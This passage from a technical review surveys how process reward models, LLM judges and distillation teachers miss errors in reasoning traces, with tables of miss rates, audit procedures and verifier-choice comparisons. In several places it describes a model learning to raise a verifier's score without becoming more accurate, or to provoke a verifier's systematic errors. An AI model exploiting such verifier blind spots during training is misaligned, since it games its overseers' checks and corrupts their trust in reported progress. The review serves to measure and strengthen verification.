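Both PRMs correctly ignored rewording. According to the study's main text, Qwen's PRM largely missed traces paired with the wrong question, while Skywork's usually cut their scores by about 0.8. The averages above, which come from the appendix, don't match this because they show a larger drop for Qwen's PRM. The main text also reports that both PRMs only partly caught invented assumptions, which seems inconsistent with Qwen's average drop of 0.78. Neither PRM was reliable on every type of change, but these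 discrepancies make it unclear which was weaker on each.

Tiwari and colleagues' results show that fluent text can keep a high PRM score after its logic breaks. Their conclusion that PRMs detect fluency more than logic goes somewhat too far, because a pure fluency detector would not have responded to the changed numbers. Some of the invented assumptions may also have been harmless if no later step used them. Training a model against a PRM's score can also raise the score without making the model more accurate.

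Style affects human readers too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and say whether it contained an error. Confident wording made people less likely to report one. If a student model learns its teacher's confident style, people could be less likely to report its errors too.

### Verdicts that follow the final answer

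A verifier can also judge the steps by the final answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three language models as judges, with a prompt that told them to emphasize the reasoning process. The researchers took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and used a program to make four damaged copies of each. The table shows how often each judge accepted each version, based on the majority of three verdicts.

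| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Final answer changed, and the same wrong number put throughout the trace | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

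The judges accepted traces with a wrong number in the middle as often as they accepted the original traces. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less strongly when the rest of the trace agreed with it. The smallest judge reacted more strongly when the rest of the trace agreed, but it still accepted most wrong answers.

Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the number they changed. Most of the solutions were very long, so some edits may have landed in side remarks, where they had little effect. That objection doesn't apply to the last row, where two judges accepted the trace more often than in the row above even though more of it was wrong.

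*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) supports the same explanation with a different method, using solutions with trivial reasoning flaws and valid answers. When the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the final answer, its verdict on the solution often flipped, so the answer was a cause of the verdict. A model that can easily solve a problem may recognize the right answer and approve the steps that lead to it. In that case, its step-level check is little better than a final-answer check.

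Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, looked for the same weakness in naturally occurring errors. Experts found that 16.98% of model responses to 2,500 science and engineering problems had a right answer and a flawed derivation. One illustration finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, 2πr. The result, 4π, happens to be right. The resulting test contains 2,530 solutions, and on those with a right answer and a flawed derivation, the verifiers did poorly:

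| Verifier | Flawed derivations rejected |
|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 4.7% |
| Tencent-Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 8.9% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 9.1% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.9% |

This weakness is not apparent from the averages over all solutions in the test, where CompassVerifier-32B gave the right verdict 73.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 81.6%. CompassVerifier and xVerify mainly compare answers, so their low rates are unsurprising. The test includes only solutions on which eight verdicts by gpt-oss-120b disagreed, which makes them harder than usual and partly explains why that model's rate is close to half. The comparison leaves out the strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged 88.6% of all the solutions correctly.

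A verifier with this weakness can still be useful in training. Wang, Guo and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model only for right answers whose derivations gpt-oss-120b approved. The model solved 37.1% of problems in the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 28.9% for a model whose reward did not depend on the derivation. But on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, it scored 31.6%, while the other model scored 41.3%.

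### Sound steps built on a false one

A false step can lead to many steps that contain no new mistake. Suppose a 24-liter tank has 12 liters left, and the student writes:

1. 12/24 is 1/4, after striking the 2s.
2. So the tank is a quarter full.
3. Three quarters of the water has gone.
4. That is 18 liters.

Steps 2 to 4 follow correctly from step 1, so a verifier that checks only whether each step follows from the one before would accept them. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls such steps accumulation errors, meaning steps that are valid in themselves but have at least one false premise. Its method first identifies the earlier steps that each step relies on, so a verifier can trace the 18 liters back to the struck digits.

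Test designers disagree about how to label these steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first wrong step. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses the false claim to reach a further conclusion, but not if it merely restates the claim. The choice changes the measured miss rate. For a verifier that flags only step 1:

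| Labeling rule | Wrong steps | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first wrong step | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Include steps that use the false claim to go further | 1, 3 and 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Include every step that depends on it | 1 to 4 | 3 of 4 |

Flagging step 1 is enough to find the inherited error, because the student used the false rule there. The error is harder to catch when the student begins by stating the rule, for example that a digit appearing in both the numerator and the denominator cancels. Each use of the rule then follows from that statement, so a verifier that accepts the statement has no basis for flagging the later steps.

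### Conditions and questions that no step shows

Some errors are omissions. When a student model divides by x without checking whether x is zero, the algebra looks correct, and a verifier can catch the error only if it detects the missing check.

PRMBench scores verifiers separately on each type of error. Each score combines how well a verifier recognizes wrong steps and sound ones, so it is not a miss rate. In early 2025, the best model scored 68.8 overall and people scored 83.8.

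| Error | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| False statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
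| False statement made with confidence | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

A redundant step doesn't make a solution wrong, and Song and colleagues treat circular reasoning as a form of redundancy. Among the other error types, PRMs did worst on missing conditions. Digit-canceling best fits the row below missing conditions, because canceling is valid for common factors but not for digits.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern among human readers. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing premise. Since they also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, a missing premise raised the rate by just 24 percentage points. Models that did the same task also had more trouble with omissions. The task involved moral judgments about pictures, so the rates may not carry over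 to mathematics. *C2-Faith* (2026) used mathematical traces and found that language-model judges overrate the completeness of traces with deleted steps.

One possible remedy is to make the student write down what is known before and after each step. *Theoria* (2026) argues that this exposes a hidden premise, because the new state contains something that the step did not justify. After division by x, for instance, the state would have to include "x is not zero". By the same reasoning, the method should have no such advantage for arithmetic errors or for a real theorem applied where its conditions fail, since the verifier still has to judge those itself.

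A misread question is harder still to spot in any single step. If a question asks how much water has gone and the student works out how much is left, every calculation can be right. To catch the error, the verifier has to compare the whole trace with the question. Qwen's PRM seems poorly suited to this, since removing the question lowered its score by only 0.07 on average.

### Facts the verifier cannot look up

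*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) distinguishes logical steps from factual ones. A verifier can check a logical step using only the trace, because the step is correct if it follows from earlier steps. A factual step is correct only if a source fully supports it, and a verifier without that source has to rely on whatever it learned in training.

A plausible but wrong step can pass when the verifier doesn't have access to the data the step describes. Tang and Yang use tables of random digits, where no one can tell that 0135 should be 8135 without seeing the table. Likewise, a verifier that reads only text can't check a claim that a dog barks in a recording.

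There is little direct evidence of how often process reward models (PRMs) accept false facts for this reason. A PRM that accepts steps by default would probably accept many false facts. Giving the verifier the relevant source should help, as should including "cannot tell" as a possible answer.

### Why inherited errors may be harder to catch

None of these studies measured how often verifiers miss errors known to come from a teacher, so the claim that such errors are harder to catch than random ones is an inference from their separate results.

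A distilled student can write its teacher's wrong steps as fluently as correct ones, whereas a random slip may leave an odd phrase or a number that doesn't fit. A student that applies the same false rule throughout a trace also avoids contradictions, which are among the errors that people and models catch more easily. In the study by Taşaltı and colleagues, two of the three judges accepted wrong answers more often when the whole trace was internally consistent.

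A verifier's mistakes may not be random, so it can miss the same error each time a student repeats it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's errors systematic when some feature of the response, such as its layout or a particular word, triggers them. During training, a model can learn to provoke systematic errors but not random ones. Suppose a verifier misses 70% of wrong steps and a student repeats its inherited error in ten traces. If the misses are independent, the verifier has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of missing all ten. If it systematically accepts that kind of step, it may miss all ten.

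Some copied errors may instead be easier to catch. Once an auditor finds a repeated error in one trace, they can look for the same faulty rule in the others. The verifier's training data may also include well-known mistakes, such as digit-canceling, correctly labeled as errors.

### Training on hard wrong steps

If PRMs miss subtle errors because they were trained on too few of them, generating more may help. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models against each other. One model, the generator, rewrites a correct step, and the other, a PRM, judges the result. The generator gains a point if the PRM accepts a wrong step, gets nothing if the PRM catches the error, and loses a point if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each right verdict and loses one for each wrong verdict. As the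 PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors to gain points.

They used the PRM to guide four other models in solving mathematics problems. They report an average accuracy gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing PRM, and 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. A plain average of the scores in their main table gives a smaller overall gain of about 2.3 points. These figures measure how often the guided models reached the right answer, not the PRM's miss rate.

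The examples are more informative about inherited errors. In one, a solution canceled a common factor that was zero at the point in question and still reached the right answer. The new PRM flagged this step, which the competing PRM missed. But the new PRM also accepted a step that applied the alternating series test to a series that didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced errors of this kind, so the PRM had little chance to learn to detect them. Training on hard wrong steps helps only with the kinds of error that the generator produces.

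The labels may also contain errors. A program labels rewritten steps as right or wrong by comparing their words, numbers and operations with a reference solution, so it could mark a valid step as wrong because it takes a different route.

### Measuring the miss rate by error type

An auditor can measure what a verifier misses by giving it sound and faulty versions of the same traces. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models reason about software vulnerabilities, used planted errors for this purpose because naturally occurring errors have no reliable labels. The procedure below combines methods from several of the studies.

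1. List the error types to test. Include any rule that the teacher may have passed on, as well as missing conditions, misread questions, false facts and ordinary miscalculations.
2. Collect traces in the student's style and have experts or a program confirm that they are sound.
3. Make a faulty version of each trace with one error of one type. Where possible, keep the final answer right. For 16/64, the sound version divides both numbers by 16, and the faulty version strikes the 6s.
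4. Make a reworded version of each sound trace as well. If the verifier rejects these more often than the originals, it is reacting to the editing.
5. Check the edits. Two human reviewers for Park and colleagues confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of the edited explanations they checked and found an unintended one in 3.3%. Also remove words that give the error away. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids "wrong", "assumes" and similar words in its faulty steps.
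6. Run the verifier on all versions in random order, with the settings it will have in use. Record whether it accepts the trace, which step it flags and why. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts flagging the wrong step separately from accepting a faulty trace, which matters because an auditor could otherwise blame the wrong rule.

Suppose 200 pairs for one error type give these results:

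| | Faulty version accepted | Faulty version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound version accepted | 120 | 64 |
| Sound version rejected | 4 | 12 |

The verifier accepted 124 of the 200 faulty versions, a miss rate of 62% (95% margin roughly 55% to 68%). It rejected the other 38%, but it also rejected 16 of the 200 sound versions, a false-alarm rate of 8%, so the planted error accounts for only about 30 of those 38 percentage points. Taşaltı and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the pairs in which the verdicts differ, to test whether the error had any effect. The verifier rejected only the faulty version in 64 pairs and only the sound version in 4. If the error had no effect, these counts should be about equal.

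A verifier's miss rate should be reported separately for each type of error. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of miscalculations and 70% of omitted conditions. On a test with 90 miscalculations and 10 omitted conditions, it would miss 16% of errors overall. If the student mostly inherited a habit of skipping conditions, the verifier would miss close to 70% of the student's errors.

Planted errors may be a poor substitute for the student's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training a model to correct planted errors worked less well than reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, even on toy problems with perfect checkers. An auditor should therefore add some wrong steps that the student actually made, found by experts who did not use the verifier being tested. An expert can turn each one into a matched pair by correcting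 the wrong step and changing only the later steps that depend on it.

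## Use the teacher to check its own student

The teacher is the most convenient verifier of a student's steps because the developer already has it running. It can score a trace by giving a probability to each token the student wrote. It can also continue a partial trace, while the auditor records how often it reaches the right answer, or critique a trace by listing the steps it marks as wrong. The same teacher can be good at one of these methods and bad at another.

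### Scoring measures agreement

Suppose a teacher strikes out shared digits in 90% of its traces and divides by a common factor in the other 10%. If each step were a single token, the log-ratio scores from on-policy distillation, log π_T − log π_S, would be as follows for 12/24:

| Student's step | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes the 2s, after fully copying the rule | 90% | 90% | 0 |
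| Strikes the 2s, after partly copying the rule | 60% | 90% | +0.41 |
| Divides by 12, after partly copying the rule | 40% | 10% | −1.39 |

The teacher does not correct an error that the student has fully copied. While the student is still learning the error, training rewards the wrong step and penalizes the correct one. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that the planted error spread rapidly when students already made it.

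A teacher without the false rule would penalize striking the 2s, so its scores might still help to find the student's own errors. In *DiffGate*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. They compared the average disagreement per token between the two models on traces with right and wrong final answers. The last column gives the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong trace shows more disagreement than a random right one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

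| Test | Disagreement, right answers | Disagreement, wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.50 |
| DeepMath, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.184 | 0.49 |
| MBPP+, programming | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.60 |

In mathematics, disagreement between teacher and student doesn't predict whether the answer is right. Summing it over the whole trace seems to work better, but the total depends heavily on the trace's length, which predicts correctness by itself. The largest disagreements often fall on ordinary words, so they don't show where the error is.

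These results come from sorting traces by final answer only. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, examined the wrong steps. The student and the teacher were the same model, but the teacher also saw a reference solution. A grading model marked errors in the student's wrong traces, and the researchers kept only the errors that two other models both confirmed. They then measured how much the reference solution changed the probability of the student's tokens just after the first error, compared with sound parts of the same trace. If this change were a useful signal, it would be clearly negative. The table gives the results for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, in standard deviations.

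| What the scoring model also saw | Logic puzzles | DeepMath, easier | DeepMath, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Its own critique of the trace | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.2's critique of the trace | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |

Even when the model was given the solution, the probabilities it assigned hardly changed in response to the errors, and on the harder problems it gave the student's wrong tokens a higher probability. The probabilities changed sharply once a good critique pointed out the errors. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires comparing the trace with the solution, which a model that only assigns probabilities never does.

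To get around this problem, *DiffGate* proposes using a final-answer check to decide where the teacher's scores apply. Its training method starts with a reward for right answers, which compares several attempts at the same question. It adds the teacher's scores only in traces with a wrong answer, gives them more weight when fewer attempts succeed, and caps them so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate.

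Compared with the reward alone, single-attempt accuracy in mathematics fell by 0.5 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 0.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. In programming, it rose by 1.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose in all four cases, by 1.1 to 5.7 points.

This method would not remove a fully copied error. On 16/64, the answer is right, so the teacher's scores don't apply. On 12/24, if the student strikes the 2s in every attempt, every attempt fails and gets the same reward, so the reward can't favor one attempt over another. The teacher's scores then get full weight, but they are zero.

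### Continuing from a mistake

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines what happens when a teacher takes over from a student that has gone wrong. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student wrote traces for 900 mathematics problems, and the researchers picked 150 with right answers and 150 with wrong ones. They cut each trace at eight points, from the start to about seven eighths of the way through. A 4-billion-parameter teacher then finished the solution 16 times from each point.

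On traces with right answers, the teacher succeeded at least 93% of the time from every cut. On the 85 wrong traces for problems that the teacher solved at least half the time from scratch, its success fell from 82% at the start to 29% at the last cut. By then, 35% of its continuations followed the student to the same wrong answer, compared with 1% of its attempts from scratch.

An auditor who has reference answers could use such a fall as a warning sign. This check is Monte Carlo estimation with the teacher as the completer, so it too misses the digit-striking error in 16/64. On 12/24, a teacher that strikes digits 90% of the time succeeds in 10% of attempts from scratch and in none after the strike, unless it corrects the error. With 16 attempts from scratch, there is a 19% chance that none succeeds, in which case the auditor can't see a fall.

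Because of this fall, much of the teacher's guidance during training comes at positions from which the teacher itself would usually fail. In this experiment, about a third of all training tokens came after a point from which the teacher succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained only on such cases. They selected problems that a Qwen3 student solved at most 75% of the time and used several methods to distill a larger Qwen3 model into it. The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling, but its accuracy on 30 competition problems also fell in all eight configurations they counted.

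The results suggest that the training lowered this student's accuracy, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student's own score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. The eight configurations also don't all test the same thing, since one had no teacher and another imitated reference solutions. The same training code raised a weaker student's accuracy on grade-school problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a simple programming error is unlikely. Yang and colleagues suspect that the teacher reinforces errors when it scores text that already contains them, but they did not test this separately.

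Two other papers describe how this could happen. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) notes that the student rarely writes the tokens that would correct a wrong trace, so under reverse KL even a teacher that favors those tokens has little influence. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the student has drifted so far that the teacher's predictions largely agree with the student's. The paper's remedy is to stop a trace when disagreement stays low for too long. This raised average accuracy by 2.66% on four mathematics tests and shortened the traces by about 60%.

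### Reading the trace and naming the errors

The teacher did much better at critiquing the same 85 traces. The researchers split each partial trace into numbered paragraphs and asked the teacher to list the errors without showing it the reference answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which did see the answer, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors valid. This share hardly depended on how well the teacher could continue the traces. It was 73% where the teacher succeeded less than 20% of the time and 74% where it succeeded at least 80% of the time.

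These percentages measure precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, not the share of real errors that the teacher found. If the teacher flags four steps and three are wrong, its precision is 75% whether the trace contains three wrong steps or thirty. The scoring is also lenient, since flagging a step that only repeats an earlier wrong result still counts as correct. Every trace in the test had a wrong answer, so the test doesn't measure how often the teacher would raise false alarms on sound traces.

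Maniparambil and colleagues come closer to measuring how many errors a critic finds. They gave three models the problem, the reference solution and a wrong trace, and asked them to list the errors with exact quotes. The table shows how often at least one quote fell within five sentences of a confirmed error.

| Critic | Logic puzzles | DeepMath, easier | DeepMath, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters, on its own traces | 20% | 18% | 21% |
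| Qwen3, 8 billion | 26% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 62% | 67% |

The small model came within five sentences of a known error in only about one in five wrong traces, even though it had the solution. This was partly because it often paraphrased when it should have quoted, or ignored the required format. GPT-5.2 did far better, but it was also one of the two models that had confirmed the errors, which probably helped its score. A critic can also get that close to an error by luck.

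The two experiments used different models and problems, so their figures can't be combined into one estimate. Together, they suggest that a teacher's critique is worth reading if it reports an error, but is weak evidence of sound reasoning if it doesn't.

Neither experiment tested inherited errors. The 85 traces came from problems that the teacher could usually solve, so most of the errors in the traces were probably the student's own.

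### Training on the teacher's critiques

The researchers who found this gap between continuing and critiquing built a training method on it, called CriticOPD. When the student's answer is right, training proceeds as in ordinary on-policy distillation. When it is wrong, the method goes through these steps:

1. The teacher receives the reference answer along with the trace. It lists the errors and suggests a short fix for each.
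2. The program keeps the trace up to the end of the paragraph with the last listed error and discards the rest.
3. The student writes a new ending with the critique and the reference answer in view.
4. The teacher scores the new ending, also with this feedback in view.
5. The student trains on the new ending without seeing the feedback, so it has to learn to make the correction unprompted.

The critique makes the teacher's scores much more useful for telling corrections from continued errors. At 132 cut points, the researchers compared a continuation that corrected the error with one that kept it. The correction scored 0.24 higher per token with ordinary scoring and 1.47 higher with the critique.

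Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, the method raised average accuracy across six mathematics tests from 50.08% to 54.65% for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 34.80% to 38.86% for the 0.6-billion-parameter student. The improved student writes about twice as much as the ordinary one (10,200 tokens per response, compared with 5,300) and does worse when responses are limited to 8,000 tokens. But length doesn't explain the whole gain, since variants of the method that produced equally long answers scored about two points lower.

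The following results come from single runs with the larger student. They show how much depends on what the critique says.

| Feedback for the new ending | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and reference answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
| A general message that the solution contains errors | 53.1% |
| Reference answer only | 48.7% |
| No rewriting (ordinary on-policy distillation) | 50.2% |

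About two thirds of the gain remained when the student was told only that it had made mistakes and should redo its reasoning. The teacher's critique still determined where the new ending began, but the details of each error seem to matter less than the method's name suggests. Showing the student only the answer did harm, as did training on traces written toward a known answer. The researchers think the student then learns to state answers without deriving them.

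CriticOPD critiques a student's work only when the final answer is wrong, so it misses inherited errors that lead to right answers. A student that strikes the 6s in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, and receives no critique. If it strikes the 2s in 12/24, it gets 1/4 again, but the teacher sees that the answer should be 1/2. This could lead the teacher to question the striking even if it normally makes the same mistake, though it could also blame a different step. The researchers did not test a teacher with a known false rule, and all of the gains are in final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the student's steps became sounder.

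### Testing the teacher on each question

A simpler precaution is to check whether the teacher can answer a question before using its scores on it. *Verify Before You Distill* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the teacher attempt each question three times and checks the final answers automatically. If at least two are right, the student trains on the teacher's scores. Otherwise, it trains on a reward for its own right answers.

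Zhang and colleagues found that a teacher's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct, although measuring confidence would take less computation. They sampled ten answers to each of 2,400 mathematics questions and 2,400 programming questions. Among the questions the teacher got right less than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong for 61% of those in mathematics and 84% of those in programming.

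The method outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation at both model sizes tested. Across seven tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following, it averaged 56.67 versus 54.57 for a 4-billion-parameter student, and 63.53 versus 62.44 for a 35-billion-parameter student. For the smaller student, the best competing method scored only 0.16 points lower.

The test should not be too strict. In a trial with five attempts per question, requiring three correct answers worked best. Requiring all five gave a score of 52.0% on one competition, below the 54.3% reached without any test, presumably because the student lost too much good guidance.

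If the teacher answers a question correctly with probability R, independently each time, the chance that it passes the two-out-of-three test is

3R² − 2R³.

The digit-striking teacher gets 12/24 right 10% of the time, so it has only a 2.8% chance of passing the test on that question. On 16/64 it is always right, so it always passes. The test therefore excludes the teacher's scores on most questions where its false rule changes the answer, but allows them where the rule happens to give the right answer. The test also needs an automatic way to check answers, so it can't be used for most proofs and open-ended questions.

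### Is checking easier than producing?

People who use a teacher as a verifier often rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, finding the factors of 10,403 takes some work, but multiplying 101 by 103 to check them is easy. If the same holds for reasoning, a teacher could catch errors in a student's trace that the teacher would also make when solving the problem.

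The CriticOPD experiment seems to support this, since the teacher's flags stayed reliable where its continuations failed. But the teacher could usually solve those problems from scratch, so the result shows that it could recognize a mistake that would have misled it halfway through a trace, not that it can check reasoning it couldn't have produced. The small critics' low success also counts against a general version of the argument, because finding an error in a long trace can be hard even with the solution available.

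Whether a teacher can catch an error its student inherited depends on why the teacher made it. If the teacher can recognize that only common factors cancel but still strikes digits in 5% of its traces, the student may copy this slip, but the teacher can reject the step when it reads the student's trace. If the teacher treats striking digits as a valid rule, checking the step is no easier than producing it, because the teacher would judge the step by the same rule that produced it. In the factoring example, checking by multiplication works only because the checker can multiply correctly.

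Repeated attempts help to tell the two apart. A teacher that strikes the digits by mistake in 5% of its traces would do so in all of three independent attempts only about once in 8,000 times, while one that does so in 90% of its traces would do so 73% of the time. But even a high rate isn't proof, since a model may habitually do something it would reject if asked about it.

It is therefore better to test directly whether the teacher can recognize its own errors. An auditor can collect false steps from the teacher's traces, identified by reference solutions or an expert, and mix them with sound steps. The teacher then judges each step several times, in a new conversation each time, without being told who wrote it. If it rejects most of the false steps and accepts most of the sound ones, it can probably recognize copies of these errors, though it may still overlook them in a long trace. If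 it keeps accepting a false step, its approval of that step in the student's work is not evidence that the step is correct, and the auditor needs a different verifier for that kind of error.

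## Choose a verifier that does not share the teacher's blind spots

When a teacher keeps accepting its own false step, the developer needs another verifier. This is usually another language model, often from a different company's model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3. Results differ on how much switching families helps, partly because the experiments measure different things.

### How much a verifier improves a solver

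In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, ranging from grade-school arithmetic and Sudoku to questions of fact. Their measure, verifier gain, assumes that a solver keeps writing new solutions until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted solution is right approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. The gain is therefore

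gain = precision − solver's accuracy.

This extends the earlier formula for picking one of many attempts to a verifier that also rejects some right ones. If it accepts a share t of right solutions and a share m of wrong ones, and the solver is right with probability s, then

precision = st / (st + (1 − s)m).

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time. A verifier that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a precision of 82%, a gain of 22 points. One that accepts 95% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones has a gain of only 4 points.

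Models gained least from checking their own solutions. For the strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gains were somewhat larger when a model checked solutions from other models in its family, and largest when it checked solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families.

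One likely reason is that models accept reasoning that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues found that miss rates were higher when two models' solutions were more similar, both within and across model families. Strong models have also often checked their work already. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Wrong answers that remain after a model checks its own work are ones it failed to catch, so a second check by the same model adds little.

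A strong solver fails mostly on hard questions, so a simpler possibility is that any verifier would struggle to reject its wrong answers. The study's averages don't rule this out.

The DeepSeek results are particularly relevant to distillation because when one DeepSeek model checks another, both are students of the same teacher. No model in the study has more than 72 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so the DeepSeek models tested must be smaller ones that learned from R1's traces. In this family, the miss rate often rose with the verifier's size.

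Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A false medical claim that a student copies from its teacher may therefore be harder for another model to catch than a copied algebra mistake.

The study judged whole solutions by their final answers, so its results show how relatedness affects whether verifiers accept wrong answers. They only suggest how relatedness might affect whether verifiers accept wrong steps.

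### Whether models accept their own errors more readily

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated a model's tendency to accept its own errors from the difficulty of those errors. Six models that can read images answered questions from five medical datasets. Every model then judged the same set of wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation that didn't identify which model had written them. The analysis accounted for some verifiers accepting more answers in general and for some models making errors that are harder for every verifier to reject.

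All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, so a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors has odds of 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept 78% of its own comparable errors, and with a ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93%.

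When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Much of the false acceptance therefore seems to come from making the same mistake twice, not just from deferring to the answer they were shown.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower test, which they call MirageCheck. The model answers the question again and turns the difference between its two answers into a small question about the image. It answers that question in a new conversation, without seeing either of the original answers. A final step decides which of the two original answers the observation supports. MirageCheck's average miss rate was 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, was only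 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

The odds ratios come from medical images and may be different for written reasoning. Using a narrow test should carry over more easily. A teacher that simplifies fractions by striking out shared digits will probably get 1/4 again if asked to simplify 12/24 a second time. Asking it whether 4 × 12 equals 24 might expose the error, because multiplication doesn't use the false rule.

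### A different family removes only part of the overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

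The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the models tend to fail on the same claims.

The study tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. To compare families, Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgment with two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe compares the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a standard statistical classifier to the activations.

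| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation on both probes, but false agreement fell by less than a point on one and rose slightly on the other.

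The formula shows why the effect is small. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 6.3%. An accurate verifier from the teacher's family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

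The choice of models explains part of the result. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these two models were less accurate than average, which raised the error rate of mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs, and the mass-mean result did not change. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the models' families are a poor guide to how often a particular pair will falsely agree.

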